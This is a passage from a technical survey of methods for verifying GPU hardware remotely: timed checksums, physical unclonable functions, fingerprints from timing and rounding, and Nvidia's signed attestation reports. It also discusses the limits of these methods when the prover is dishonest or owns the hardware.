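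A longer challenge would widen the gap, but it would also take the verifier longer to check. This checksum has no shortcut like Freivalds' test for matrix products, so the verifier repeats the whole calculation on an ordinary processor. Half a second of work for the GPU takes 22 seconds on the AMD machine and 102 on the Intel machine. The Intel figure matters more because SAGE's verifier runs in an Intel enclave, which AMD processors don't have. A challenge ten times as long would take the Intel machine 17 minutes to check. The verifier chooses the nonces, so it can do this work before sending the challenge, but it needs new nonces every time.

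### The missing defence against copying

The very precise timings come from SAGE's basic loop, which doesn't rewrite itself and so lacks an important defence. Pioneer uses jump addresses to detect an altered program that computes its checksum over a clean copy. SAGE is supposed to detect this by having the loop use the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass. A cheat who runs one copy and reads another would have to make each change in both, which takes extra time.

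Rewriting an instruction slows the A100 down because the chip caches recent instructions and would otherwise keep using the old version. The A100 has no command for clearing this cache, so the program has to push the old instruction out by running more code than the cache can hold. Ivanov and colleagues lengthened the loop from 428 instructions to 8,342. The GPU then spent much of its time waiting for instructions and reached only 75% of its peak speed. A cheat might be able to use some of that idle time. One extra instruction is also a much smaller fraction of a loop this long. Ivanov and colleagues didn't report a tampering test for this version.

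They recovered the lost speed by adding a short inner loop, which the GPU repeats 5,000 times on each pass. But the Intel processor then took 39 minutes to check the result, which they considered impractical. A command for clearing the instruction cache would solve the problem. They think Nvidia could add one with little or no change to the hardware, since a similar command already exists for data.

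### Does the checksum read everything?

The SAGE paper also contains a puzzling calculation. The checksum reads random locations, so it could miss an altered one. Ivanov and colleagues assume 524,288 possible locations and 2.5 million reads, and calculate the chance that a given location is never read as

(1 − 1/524,288)^2,500,000 = 0.0085.

They call this negligible, but a prover who changed one word would go undetected about once in 118 attempts. The timing experiments used only 100,000 passes. With one read per pass, the chance of missing a given location would be 0.83. In the 2022 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues used a million reads and put this chance at 0.082, but the formula there gives 0.148.

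The checksum is probably much more thorough than these figures indicate. The formula counts one read per pass, but the GPU runs 216 blocks of threads, each with its own sequence of reads. If every block makes one independent read per pass, 100,000 passes produce 21.6 million reads, and the chance of missing a given location is about one in 10¹⁸. The number of locations may also be too high, because the paper elsewhere gives the size of the checked area as 524,288 bytes, which is 131,072 words.

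### From a correct checksum to a trusted program

A correct checksum describes the GPU at one moment, and the user's program still has to run afterwards. SAGE uses the checksum to set up a secret key for this purpose. The GPU can't start with a secret, because an attacker may have read everything in its memory, so it generates random numbers from the unpredictable results of many threads changing the same data at once. It takes about 8 milliseconds to produce 256 random bits. The exchange then works as follows:

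1. The verifier prepares a message for the key exchange, hashes it twice and sends the result as the challenge.
2. The GPU computes the checksum, combines it with a random number and hashes the combination three times.
3. The GPU sends the final hash, with a tag that only someone who knows the checksum can compute.
4. The verifier checks the tag and the response time.
5. Each side reveals its earlier hashes one by one, which ties its later messages to its first one, and both calculate a shared key.

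An attacker can also compute the checksum, but not before the deadline. By then, the GPU's final hash has fixed which random number the rest of the exchange must use. Ivanov and colleagues verified this reasoning with an automated protocol checker, assuming that the checksum stays secret until the deadline.

The checksum program starts the user's program itself, so no other software can take over in between. The user's program also has to fill the GPU, because otherwise an attacker could run something else on the idle parts. For programs that run longer than about 14 milliseconds, SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time, not counting encryption. The guarantee lasts only until the program ends, so the next program needs another checksum.

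SAGE is meant for a user who trusts the machine's owner but fears that someone has broken into it remotely. In the 2022 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues allowed the attacker physical access to the server. The published version assumes that the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and that the attacker can change only software. This excludes a prover who owns the GPU and wants to mislead the verifier. Such an owner could overclock the chip or install a faster one, and either change could easily cancel out a margin of less than 1%.

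### When someone finds faster code

Even when the hardware is exactly as claimed, Pioneer and SAGE are secure only if nobody can compute the same checksum faster. Seshadri and colleagues hoped that tools that automatically search for the fastest possible code might one day prove that no faster version exists, but their checksum code was too long for the tools available in 2005.

SAGE's arithmetic alternates left shifts with right shifts, which blocks a simple shortcut. If all the shifts went left, a cheat could replace several steps with one multiplication. For example, shifting a binary number three places to the left multiplies it by 8, so adding the result to the original multiplies it by 9. Doing the same with a shift of one place multiplies it by 3, so a single multiplication by 27 could replace both steps. Right shifts discard bits, so they can't be combined this way. Ivanov and colleagues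 still expect that shortcuts exist for some long sequences or badly chosen shifts, so they interrupt the arithmetic with memory reads, hoping to keep each stretch too short for a shortcut to save time.

Artificial intelligence has made this kind of search much easier. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, had made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. FlashAttention is a widely used GPU routine that experts had already optimised heavily. A similar gain on SAGE is unlikely because its basic loop already keeps the chip 99% busy, so a faster version would need fewer instructions, not just a better arrangement of them. But a much smaller gain could be enough for a cheat. If an attack added ten instructions to the loop of 428, saving ten elsewhere would hide it completely.

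Verifiers can use the same tools to improve their checksums before attackers do, but they have the harder task. They have to find the fastest version, or come extremely close, while a cheat only needs to find one slightly faster than theirs and keep it secret. A deadline that was safe when the verifier set it could therefore become unsafe without the verifier knowing.

Another defence is to generate a new checksum program for every challenge, as Genuinity did, so that the prover has only a few seconds to speed it up. But the verifier then has to produce a nearly optimal program each time, because the prover can remove any obvious inefficiencies with an ordinary optimising compiler.

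### Proving a minimum

Gligor and Woo's polynomial, from 2019, replaces the assumption that nobody knows faster code with a mathematical proof. Doku and Dinda reproduce the definition and the main results. The device's memory contains the words *v*₀ to *v*_*d*. The verifier chooses a random number *x* and *k* further random numbers *r*₀ to *r*_(*k*−1), and the device computes

*H* = Σ (*v*ᵢ XOR *s*ᵢ) × *x*^*i* (mod *p*),

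where *p* is a large prime and

*s*ᵢ = Σ *r*ⱼ × (*i* + 1)^*j* (mod *p*).

The numbers *s*ᵢ disguise the contents of memory. Any *k* of them behave like independent random numbers, so the prover can no longer easily skip a long run of zeros. If the prover changes the memory, the result stays the same with probability at most 1/(*p* − 1), or about one in four billion for a 32-bit prime.

The device evaluates the polynomial with Horner's rule. For example, it rewrites *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³ as

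*a* + *x*(*b* + *x*(*c* + *dx*)).

This takes three multiplications, compared with six if the device computes each term separately. For ordinary real numbers, mathematicians have proved that no general method needs fewer operations. For remainders modulo a prime, faster methods can exist. Gligor and Woo therefore limit time and memory together, and prove that no program can match Horner's rule on both. On their model of a computer, a program that gives the right answer needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and

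(6*k* − 4) × 6*d*

clock cycles, except with probability at most 3/*p*. For *k* = 4 and *d* = 50,000, the minimum is 6 million cycles.

No AI system, however capable, can find a program that breaks this limit on the model, but it could still look for differences between the model and a real chip. Ivanov and colleagues note that the proof assumes every instruction takes one unit of time. Many real processors start several instructions in the same cycle, and some can apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

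Doku and Dinda built TrustCheckpoints to test how well the theory holds on real hardware, and they call it the first working implementation. A separate microcontroller sends their ARM board the challenge and a command to restore a saved snapshot of its registers and memory, so the verifier knows exactly what they should contain. The microcontroller then times the answer, which avoids most of the variation in network delay. The board evaluates the polynomial over its fast memory, including the evaluation program itself, so any malware has to keep swapping itself in and out of slower memory.

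Their experiments tested this kind of malware but did not test a faster way to evaluate the polynomial. The swapping added as little as 0.01% to the running time, so a program that ran only slightly faster than theirs on the board's processor could hide the added time. To rule this out, someone would have to prove a minimum running time for the actual processor, accounting for everything it can do in parallel.

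For a GPU, that proof would have to cover thousands of arithmetic units working at once. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adapting Gligor and Woo's method to GPUs, but leave this for future work. They also estimate that evaluating the polynomial for a large number of words takes minutes, which makes large memories a further difficulty.

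## Recognising a chip by its physical and numerical quirks

A timed checksum can show which code ran, but two chips of the same model give the same checksum in almost the same time. To recognise one chip, the verifier needs a device fingerprint, a measurable pattern that distinguishes it from other chips. Manufacturing leaves such patterns in every chip. Rounding behaviour can identify only a chip's model, because all chips of one design round numbers in the same way.

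### Circuits that differ by accident

No factory can make two transistors exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose response to a challenge depends on these small differences. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a row of switches, often 64. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which either sends the signals straight on or crosses them over. The circuit outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. Delays in the wires and transistors vary from chip to chip, so the same challenge can produce different outputs on different chips.

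While the verifier has access to the chip, it has to enrol the chip by sending random challenges and recording the answers. Later it sends some of those challenges again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. It uses each challenge-answer pair only once, because anyone who saw the answer could replay it. A verifier that uses 128 pairs an hour has to record about 1.1 million for a year of checks.

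A PUF is stable if a chip gives the same answer each time it gets the same challenge, and unique if different chips answer differently. Ideally, two chips disagree on half of the challenges. If they disagreed on all, anyone with one chip could predict the other's answers by swapping ones and zeros.

Heat, voltage and ageing change a circuit's delays, so the verifier has to tolerate some wrong answers. Suppose 5% of a chip's answers change between enrolment and a later check. Out of 128 answers, the right chip gets about 6 wrong and a different chip about 64. If the verifier accepts up to 32 wrong answers and errors are independent, the right chip almost never fails, and a different chip passes less than once in 100 million checks. But a hot chip may get many answers wrong at once, so it makes sense to enrol the chip at several temperatures and discard the challenges whose answers change.

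A chip that derives a secret key from its PUF needs every bit of the key to be correct. One remedy is to XOR each key bit with five PUF answers at enrolment and store the five results. To recover the key bit, the chip XORs the stored results with fresh readings of the same answers and takes a majority vote. With 5% noise, the vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and stronger error-correcting codes fail less often. The stored results don't reveal the key bit, provided the answers are unbiased and unpredictable.

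### Predicting the answers

The word "unclonable" applies only to the physical circuit. An attacker may still be able to write software that gives the same answers. In the arbiter PUF, each switch adds a small, fixed amount to one signal's lead, and each crossing reverses the lead built up so far. With 64 switches, the final lead is

*w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*₆₅φ₆₅,

where the *w*'s are fixed for each chip and every φ is +1 or −1 and follows from the challenge. The answer depends only on whether the sum is positive. There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges but only 65 unknown numbers, and a simple learning program can estimate those from a modest sample of pairs.

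*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends two measures of such attacks. One is the model's accuracy on challenges outside its training data, where guessing scores 50%. The other is the number of pairs the attacker needs to reach a chosen accuracy, because the same attack may need far more data to break one design than another. An attacker can pass with an imperfect model. In the 128-answer test above, a model with 75% accuracy would make 32 mistakes on average and pass about half the time.

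One defence is to run several races on the same challenge and XOR the results, so that the answer no longer depends on a single sum. But this also makes errors more common. If each race gives a wrong result 5% of the time, the XOR of four races is wrong 17% of the time and the XOR of eight is wrong 28% of the time. With eight, the genuine chip would usually fail the test. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, neural networks later learned several supposedly harder variants of the arbiter PUF from fewer challenge-response pairs than earlier attacks had needed.

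Another defence is to hide the raw answers behind a hash function on the chip, as in the controlled functions that Gassend and colleagues proposed in 2002. A one-bit error in an answer would completely change its hash, so the chip has to correct errors before hashing. A designer can also limit how many challenge-response pairs an attacker sees. In hardware verification, however, the prover owns the chip and can query it as often as it likes unless the chip itself enforces the limit.

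Designers continue to propose resistant circuits. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested one against five kinds of learned model. The models predicted the training answers almost perfectly, but the best scored only 53.27% on new ones. An attacker with that accuracy would pass the 128-answer test about once in three million tries. However, the designers chose the attacks themselves, and a model tailored to this circuit's structure might succeed where these standard ones failed.

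### Telling identical GPUs apart

A rented GPU normally has no PUF that the customer can query, so researchers have looked for manufacturing differences in its other parts. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) measured such differences from a web page to show that websites could track people whose computers were supposedly identical. Its script draws a set of points and gives one of them a long calculation and the rest almost nothing to do, so the drawing time depends mainly on the part of the GPU that handles the long calculation. Repeating this for different points gives a list of times that reflects the speeds of the GPU's separate execution units.

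A classifier trained on measurements from ten office PCs with the same Nvidia GTX 1650 card matched new measurements to the right PC 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On 23 PCs with the same Intel graphics, the best result was 63.7%. To check that the pattern came from the graphics processor, researchers swapped parts between two older PCs. Swapping the hard drives made no difference, but when they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the classifier's labels moved with them.

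An accuracy of 95.8% means about one mistake in 24 measurements, which is too many for a verifier that acts on a single measurement. The classifier also had to choose one of ten known machines, whereas a verifier needs to recognise when a chip isn't on its list. However, browsers restrict access to the GPU, and a customer who can run programs on it directly can measure much more precisely.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 data-centre cards by having each multiprocessor time its access to a cache shared by all the multiprocessors on its card. The two cards' average delays were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But the delays for individual multiprocessors typically differed between the cards by about 12 cycles, far more than the measurement noise of 0.006 cycles.

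Part of this difference probably comes from how Nvidia handles defects. An L40 chip has 144 multiprocessors, of which Nvidia enables 142. The two disabled ones can be chosen in 10,296 ways, so a group of about 120 cards would have at least an even chance of including two with the same pattern. Other manufacturing variation would have to distinguish cards with the same pattern, and a comparison of only two cards can't show how reliably it does.

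*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports a larger test on 24 rented H200s. Each GPU ran a 2.9-second fingerprinting program ten times with each of two seeds. Fingerprints from the same GPU were generally much closer to each other than to those from other GPUs, although some GPUs occasionally produced an outlier. This is the most relevant evidence for AI hardware, but a large data centre has thousands of GPUs, and the chance that two look alike grows with the number of pairs, which rises from 276 among 24 GPUs to about 50 million among 10,000.

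### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay also time each multiprocessor separately. Their program has one multiprocessor at a time read from a series of memory locations, with each read waiting for the one before. This produces a table of delays with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each location. They tested the table's stability on an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, taking one snapshot a minute. The typical variation in a multiprocessor's delay was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and the average over the whole chip drifted by only 0.029 cycles.

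They told this chip from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy by comparing such tables. They rescaled each row to remove differences in overall speed, then matched it to the most similar of the other rows. Each of the 358 rows matched another row from the same chip. But the two products have 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so counting the rows in each table would have been enough to tell them apart.

They cite Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) and Dutta and colleagues (2023) as evidence that chips of the same model can be told apart, but that research is mainly about programs that spy on other programs through shared GPU hardware. The L40 and H200 tests are more direct evidence, but they use different programs, so they support the general idea more than this particular fingerprint.

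A second experiment tests whether the GPU is the type the provider claims. The program spreads 64 test locations across the GPU's main memory and bypasses the caches, so each delay depends on where the data is physically stored. It then sorts the multiprocessors into two groups by which locations they reach fastest.

| GPU | Multiprocessors | Groups found | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
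| V100 | 80 | None | – |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

The results fit the chips' designs. The V100 has one undivided cache, the H200's cache has two halves, and the B200 is two chips joined together. On the B200, a read takes about 278 cycles on the same side of the join and 308 across it, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds.

A provider that bills for a B200 and supplies a V100 would therefore fail this test if it reported the timings honestly. Closely related products are harder to separate. The H100 belongs to the same generation as the H200, and its most common version also has 132 multiprocessors, so the split alone probably wouldn't distinguish them, though the amount of memory would. Alpay and Alpay tested only one GPU of each type, so their results don't show how much the pattern varies within a type.

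### Rounding as a sign of the model

The verifier can also look for signs of a GPU's model in its numerical results. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen matrices to Nvidia's tensor cores to work out how the cores add numbers. Those of the A100's generation add eight products to a running total, round, and then add the next eight, while those of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once. Both discard digits that are too small compared with the largest number in the group.

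Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the tenth is about four billionths, and the rest are zero. The A100 adds the first eight products, gets zero, and then adds the tenth, so its answer is about four billionths. The H100 handles the tenth product in the same step as 1 and −1 and discards it, so its answer is zero. A language model performs billions of additions for every word, and differences like this slightly change the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

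Chips of the same model don't differ numerically. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran the same language models on A100s from two cloud providers and got bit-for-bit identical results. However, updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, and processing more requests together could also change the results. A verifier therefore must know the software and the number of requests in each batch before it can attribute a difference to the hardware.

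### Guessing the hardware from a model's output

A customer who buys access to a language model over the internet can't run test programs on the provider's GPU, but may be able to see the probabilities the model assigns to each word. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to guess the hardware. They asked models to produce random words, which gives many words similar probabilities, and trained a classifier on the binary digits of the returned probabilities.

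In the main test, the researchers knew which model the provider was running. The classifier had to choose among 18 combinations of three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the model. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It was always right with BF16 and right about two-thirds of the time with FP16. In a more realistic test with commercial-style serving software and 16 combinations, its accuracy was 99.1%.

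The method has little value when the customer doesn't know the model. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on some language models and tested them on recognising which of four number formats other models used. Average accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. Recognising a GPU under those conditions would probably be harder, because the number format usually affects the results more than the GPU does.

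Rounding differences can't distinguish some GPUs. In tests with image classifiers, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti were indistinguishable because they belong to the same generation and calculate in the same way. Fingerprints based on other properties can also be the same for several products. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists "clock fingerprints" for many combinations of GPU and software. With one software version, a consumer RTX 4090 and a data-centre L40S had the same fingerprint. An H100's fingerprint changed when its software changed.

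Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider who wants to hide its hardware can randomly flip a few of the lowest digits in its results. It could also use software that makes different GPUs produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that does this, bit for bit, on three generations of Nvidia GPU for the matrix products tested. Using such software wouldn't be suspicious, because people have good reasons to want reproducible results. A verifier can still require software that preserves the differences between GPUs.

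### Tying a memory test to a GPU model

Monfared and colleagues use rounding to strengthen their residency test. They want to stop the prover from keeping the test data on a different type of GPU and answering from there. Before the test:

1. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input, in several different shapes.
2. It records the rounding errors and hashes them into a short key.
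3. It uses the key to generate a mask as long as the stored data, and XORs the two.

A GPU with different rounding errors gets a different key, so its mask is different and it answers every later challenge incorrectly. A GPU of the right model passes even if it isn't the individual GPU the prover declared, and Monfared and colleagues accept this.

They call the method "not a secure binding". The input never changes, so the key is always the same, and a prover that once had access to the right model of GPU could save the key and use it on any other hardware. A prover could also compute the key without the GPU, because software can now reproduce the rounding behaviour. Badash and colleagues' software matched all of 100,000 random tensor-core multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's emulator did the same for whole sections of a language model as run on the A100, L40, L40S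 and H100.

The verifier could strengthen the method by deriving the input from a nonce and setting a deadline. A dishonest prover would then have to imitate the right GPU's rounding before the deadline on every challenge. Cankaya estimates that emulation multiplies the amount of computation by at least ten, and ordinary processors are already much slower than GPUs. Another type of GPU might be able to imitate the rounding fast enough with integer arithmetic, so the verifier would have to measure how fast this can be done before choosing a deadline. The verifier can also use emulation to calculate the right answer without owning every model of GPU.

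### When the host lies about the measurements

Physical fingerprints have a similar problem, because the timing programs run on the prover's machine and the verifier receives only numbers. In Alpay and Alpay's test, the RTX 5090's fingerprint is a table of 5,440 numbers, with 170 rows and 32 columns. A dishonest prover could record them once, swap the GPU, and submit the old numbers whenever the verifier asks. If the verifier rejects exact copies, the prover can add random variation of about 0.09 cycles.

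The hashes in Alpay and Alpay's certificate protect the numbers from changes after the host submits them, but can't show that they came from a real measurement. Adding a nonce to the certificate would prove only that someone assembled it recently. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check for "cooperative hosts". It could still catch an honest provider's mistake or a reseller who passes on the wrong GPU without tampering with the software.

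To resist a dishonest host, the challenge has to determine what the GPU measures. The verifier could name a random sequence of multiprocessors and memory locations and ask for the total delay. There are too many possible sequences for the host to record an answer to each. But if the total is just the sum of the separate delays, the host can calculate any answer from the original table alone. The arbiter PUF has the same weakness, since a few unknown numbers determine its answers to a vast number of challenges. A secure version would need delays that affect one another in ways that are hard to learn. The H200 test varied its fingerprints with a seed, but two seeds are too few to show whether someone could predict the fingerprint for a third.

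The verifier could instead use its own clock. A difference of 15.5 nanoseconds is too small to measure over a network, but a chain of a million reads would turn it into 15.5 milliseconds. The host would have to do the reads if each one determined the location of the next and the final value depended on all of them. This would expose a slower GPU. A faster GPU could pass by waiting before it answered, and the host could secretly assign the reads to whichever multiprocessor had the most suitable delay. Timing from outside can therefore rule out some substitutes, but it can't easily identify a particular chip.

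Fingerprints are more useful when the verifier can trust the software that measures them. An inspector could start the machine from their own disk, measure every GPU, and compare the results with those from the last visit. A match would be evidence of identity that doesn't depend on a secret key in the chip. But visits might be months apart, and the fingerprint would have to remain recognisable as the chip aged. Alpay and Alpay's stability test lasted six hours. Laor and colleagues followed 21 computers for 24 days, and accuracy had already begun to fall slightly in one of the two browsers they used.

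## Secret keys inside the chip and signed reports

A host can lie about a chip's fingerprint because it controls the program that takes the measurements. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The chip signs messages with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The verifier then doesn't need a tight deadline or earlier access to the chip, but it must know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's maker vouches for this in a certificate, a signed statement about who holds a key.

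### One exchange with an H100

Each time a recent Nvidia GPU starts, it mixes its own fused secret with hashes of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier's software checks a report from an H100:

1. The software collects five certificates. Nvidia's root key vouches for a key for the GPU model, which vouches for a factory key, which vouches for the chip's fused key, which vouches for the signing key.
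2. It checks the signatures in this chain. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
3. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends the GPU a nonce.
5. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, its driver and firmware versions, and 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.
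6. The software checks the signature and the nonce.
7. It downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the report.

Deriving the signing key from the firmware limits the damage if a faulty version leaks the key. After an update, the chip has a new signing key and a certificate that identifies the new firmware. Anyone who stole the old key can still sign reports for the old version, but not for the corrected one. The fused secret never changes, so if it leaks, Nvidia can only revoke the chip's certificate.

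The revocation check needs a nonce too, because a prover could otherwise replay a reply from before Nvidia revoked the certificate. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists this nonce as optional, so the verifier has to make sure its software uses one.

### Who vouches for what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a standard vocabulary for these exchanges and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The attester is the device that reports on itself. The verifier checks the report, and a separate role, the relying party, acts on the result. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to report accurately, and a reference value provider publishes the hashes of acceptable software.

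In Nvidia's scheme, the GPU is the attester, and Nvidia is both endorser and reference value provider. Nvidia also runs a cloud service, described in its *Architecture Overview*, that checks the report and returns a signed result. The prover can show this result to others like a passport. Anyone who accepts it has to check that it contains a nonce they chose.

A verifier that runs the checking software itself still depends on Nvidia for data. Intel's local checker for Nvidia GPUs, for example, gets the correct hashes and revocation status from Nvidia. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores copies of this data on the premises, under an agreement with Nvidia. A stored copy could miss a recent revocation.

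### What a valid report shows

A valid report shows that, after the verifier chose a nonce, someone signed it with a key that Nvidia certified for a genuine GPU. If the key is still secret, the signer was the GPU itself, running firmware that Nvidia recognises.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every claim in a checked report. The claims include the GPU's model and a unique identifier, so the verifier can tell apart two H100s that a timing test might not distinguish. They also include whether secure boot and debugging are on. A verifier should normally reject a GPU in debugging mode even if the report's signature is valid, because debugging tools may let the owner observe or change what the chip does.

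Nothing on the list describes how much work the GPU did, which programs it ran or where it is. An idle GPU can give the same report as one that is training a hidden model. A provider could also keep one genuine H100 to answer challenges and run its customers' jobs on cheaper cards, or use a genuine H100 in another building.

Matching hashes show only that the firmware is a version Nvidia released. That version could still have bugs or hidden functions, and outsiders can't easily check because Nvidia keeps most of the relevant code secret.

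### Extending the report to the code

Confidential computing can connect the report to a particular program. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's operating system doesn't have. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode for GPUs works only with such a virtual machine. The driver inside the virtual machine sets up secret keys with the GPU, which protect the data the two exchange over PCIe.

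In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the host from most of its controls. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million control locations on an H100. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned data, compared with only 1,042 (0.02%) in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't published what those 1,042 locations do.

The GPU's report covers its own firmware, so evidence about the program has to come from the CPU. The CPU signs a separate report that includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. According to Intel's setup guide, a verifier can check that the signature comes from a genuine Intel CPU, that the CPU's security software is up to date and that the hash is the expected one. The report also has a field that the virtual machine fills in itself, and the program can use this field to bind a result to the report. It calculates

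*d* = hash(nonce, input, output, GPU report)

and puts *d* in the field. The CPU signs *d* together with the hash of the virtual machine, so the prover can't change the output afterwards without being caught. If there are many results, the virtual machine can instead create a key pair when it starts, put a hash of the public key in the field and sign each result with the private key.

The verifier can then reason that a genuine CPU started a virtual machine with known code, that this code checks the GPU's report and sends work only to a GPU that passes, and that the same code produced this output. The code could also count the operations it runs and keep a list of jobs, giving the verifier evidence about the amount of work and about other uses of the GPU.

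This evidence has gaps. The hash covers the virtual machine only as it was at startup, so a program that later loads a model or more code must also record hashes of those. The prover can also shut down the virtual machine, use the GPU for something else, and then restart it. A list of jobs is therefore evidence that the GPU did nothing else only if it accounts for all the time between jobs.

The link between the CPU and GPU also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves the markers that control their order in ordinary memory, so a dishonest host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The host could also interfere with the signals confirming that the GPU has erased old data. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They couldn't determine how well Nvidia protects the part of its software that launches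 computations, because that code is closed.

### Which GPUs support it

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the H100 generation, so the A100 and V100 don't have it. The table combines Nvidia's list of validated hardware for one of its standard designs with Nvidia's description of its newest system.

| Product | What confidential computing can cover |
|---|---|
| H100, H200 | One GPU, or a server with eight |
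| B200 | One GPU or several |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | One GPU |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs |

Support for several GPUs matters because large models don't fit on one. This support is fairly new for the B200, since release notes from Nvidia (2025) covered only one B200 at a time. Vera Rubin has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

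Protection differs between GPU generations. In the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200, the reports cover all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but Nvidia removed encryption from the NVLink connections to make them faster. Someone who could tap those connections might read or change the data. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

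Nvidia's list of validated hardware contains no consumer cards. For those and for older data-centre GPUs, a verifier still needs timing tests or fingerprints.

### When the prover holds the machine

A signature can be trusted only if the key that made it is secret. The verifier has to trust that Nvidia designed the chip to keep the fused secret inside, that nobody copied the secret in the factory, and that nobody has stolen the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates. A thief with one of those keys could create valid certificates for GPUs that don't exist.

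The verifier also has to trust that whoever holds the machine can't extract its keys. Confidential computing protects a customer from a dishonest cloud provider's software and from some physical interference, such as tapping the PCIe link. But Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. A prover who owns the hardware has years to attempt such attacks in private.

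In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from the processors. SecurityWeek reported that this also broke attestation for Nvidia GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's virtual machine. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that it doesn't aim to protect against such attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it has no plans for a fix. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company did release fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

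A software update can't repair the affected memory encryption, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. The verifier therefore needs to know who has physical control of the machine, but the CPU's report often doesn't include this. The developer gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its cloud's confidential virtual machines. Someone could run that firmware on a machine in a private laboratory and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

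Intel has since proposed a partial remedy. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The statement includes an identity number that also appears in the CPU's report, and the verifier checks that the two match. A report forged with a key from another machine should therefore fail. Intel has released free tools for making and checking these statements.

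The proposal relies on expiry dates and doesn't include a way to revoke a single statement. Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise. A statement also doesn't stop an owner from extracting the key of its own machine. It helps a customer who trusts Google but wants to confirm that the machine is Google's. A state that suspects the owner learns nothing from the owner's signature. However, Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspector could issue short-lived statements for machines in a guarded room.

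### Whether rivals could trust the maker

Cloud customers have good reason to rely on the chip maker's keys. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that confidential computing separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. To cheat, a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help, an undiscovered flaw or a physical attack. The Ritual developer argues that a physical attack in a large commercial data centre would be hard to hide, because the attackers would have to get past guards and involve several people who might talk. The developer concludes that relying on the data centre's physical security is the most practical option for now.

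That argument is much weaker for an agreement between rival states, because the guards may work for the prover. The chip's maker is also subject to its own government. The developer suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of the secret keys in the chips they sell, and that a government could order them to hand these over in secret, but describes this as speculative. Even without those copies, a government could deceive a foreign verifier by ordering the maker to certify a false key or approve firmware that misreports what the chip is doing. The resulting reports would pass every check. For this reason, Cankaya's inspection scheme relies mainly on physical security.

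The problem depends on who is checking whom. Suppose the United States wants to check Nvidia GPUs in China. It may trust Nvidia, but it has to worry that the Chinese operator has extracted the keys. If China wants to check GPUs in the United States, it has to trust a company the American government can give orders to. An agreement that relied only on signed reports would give both sides a reason to doubt those reports.

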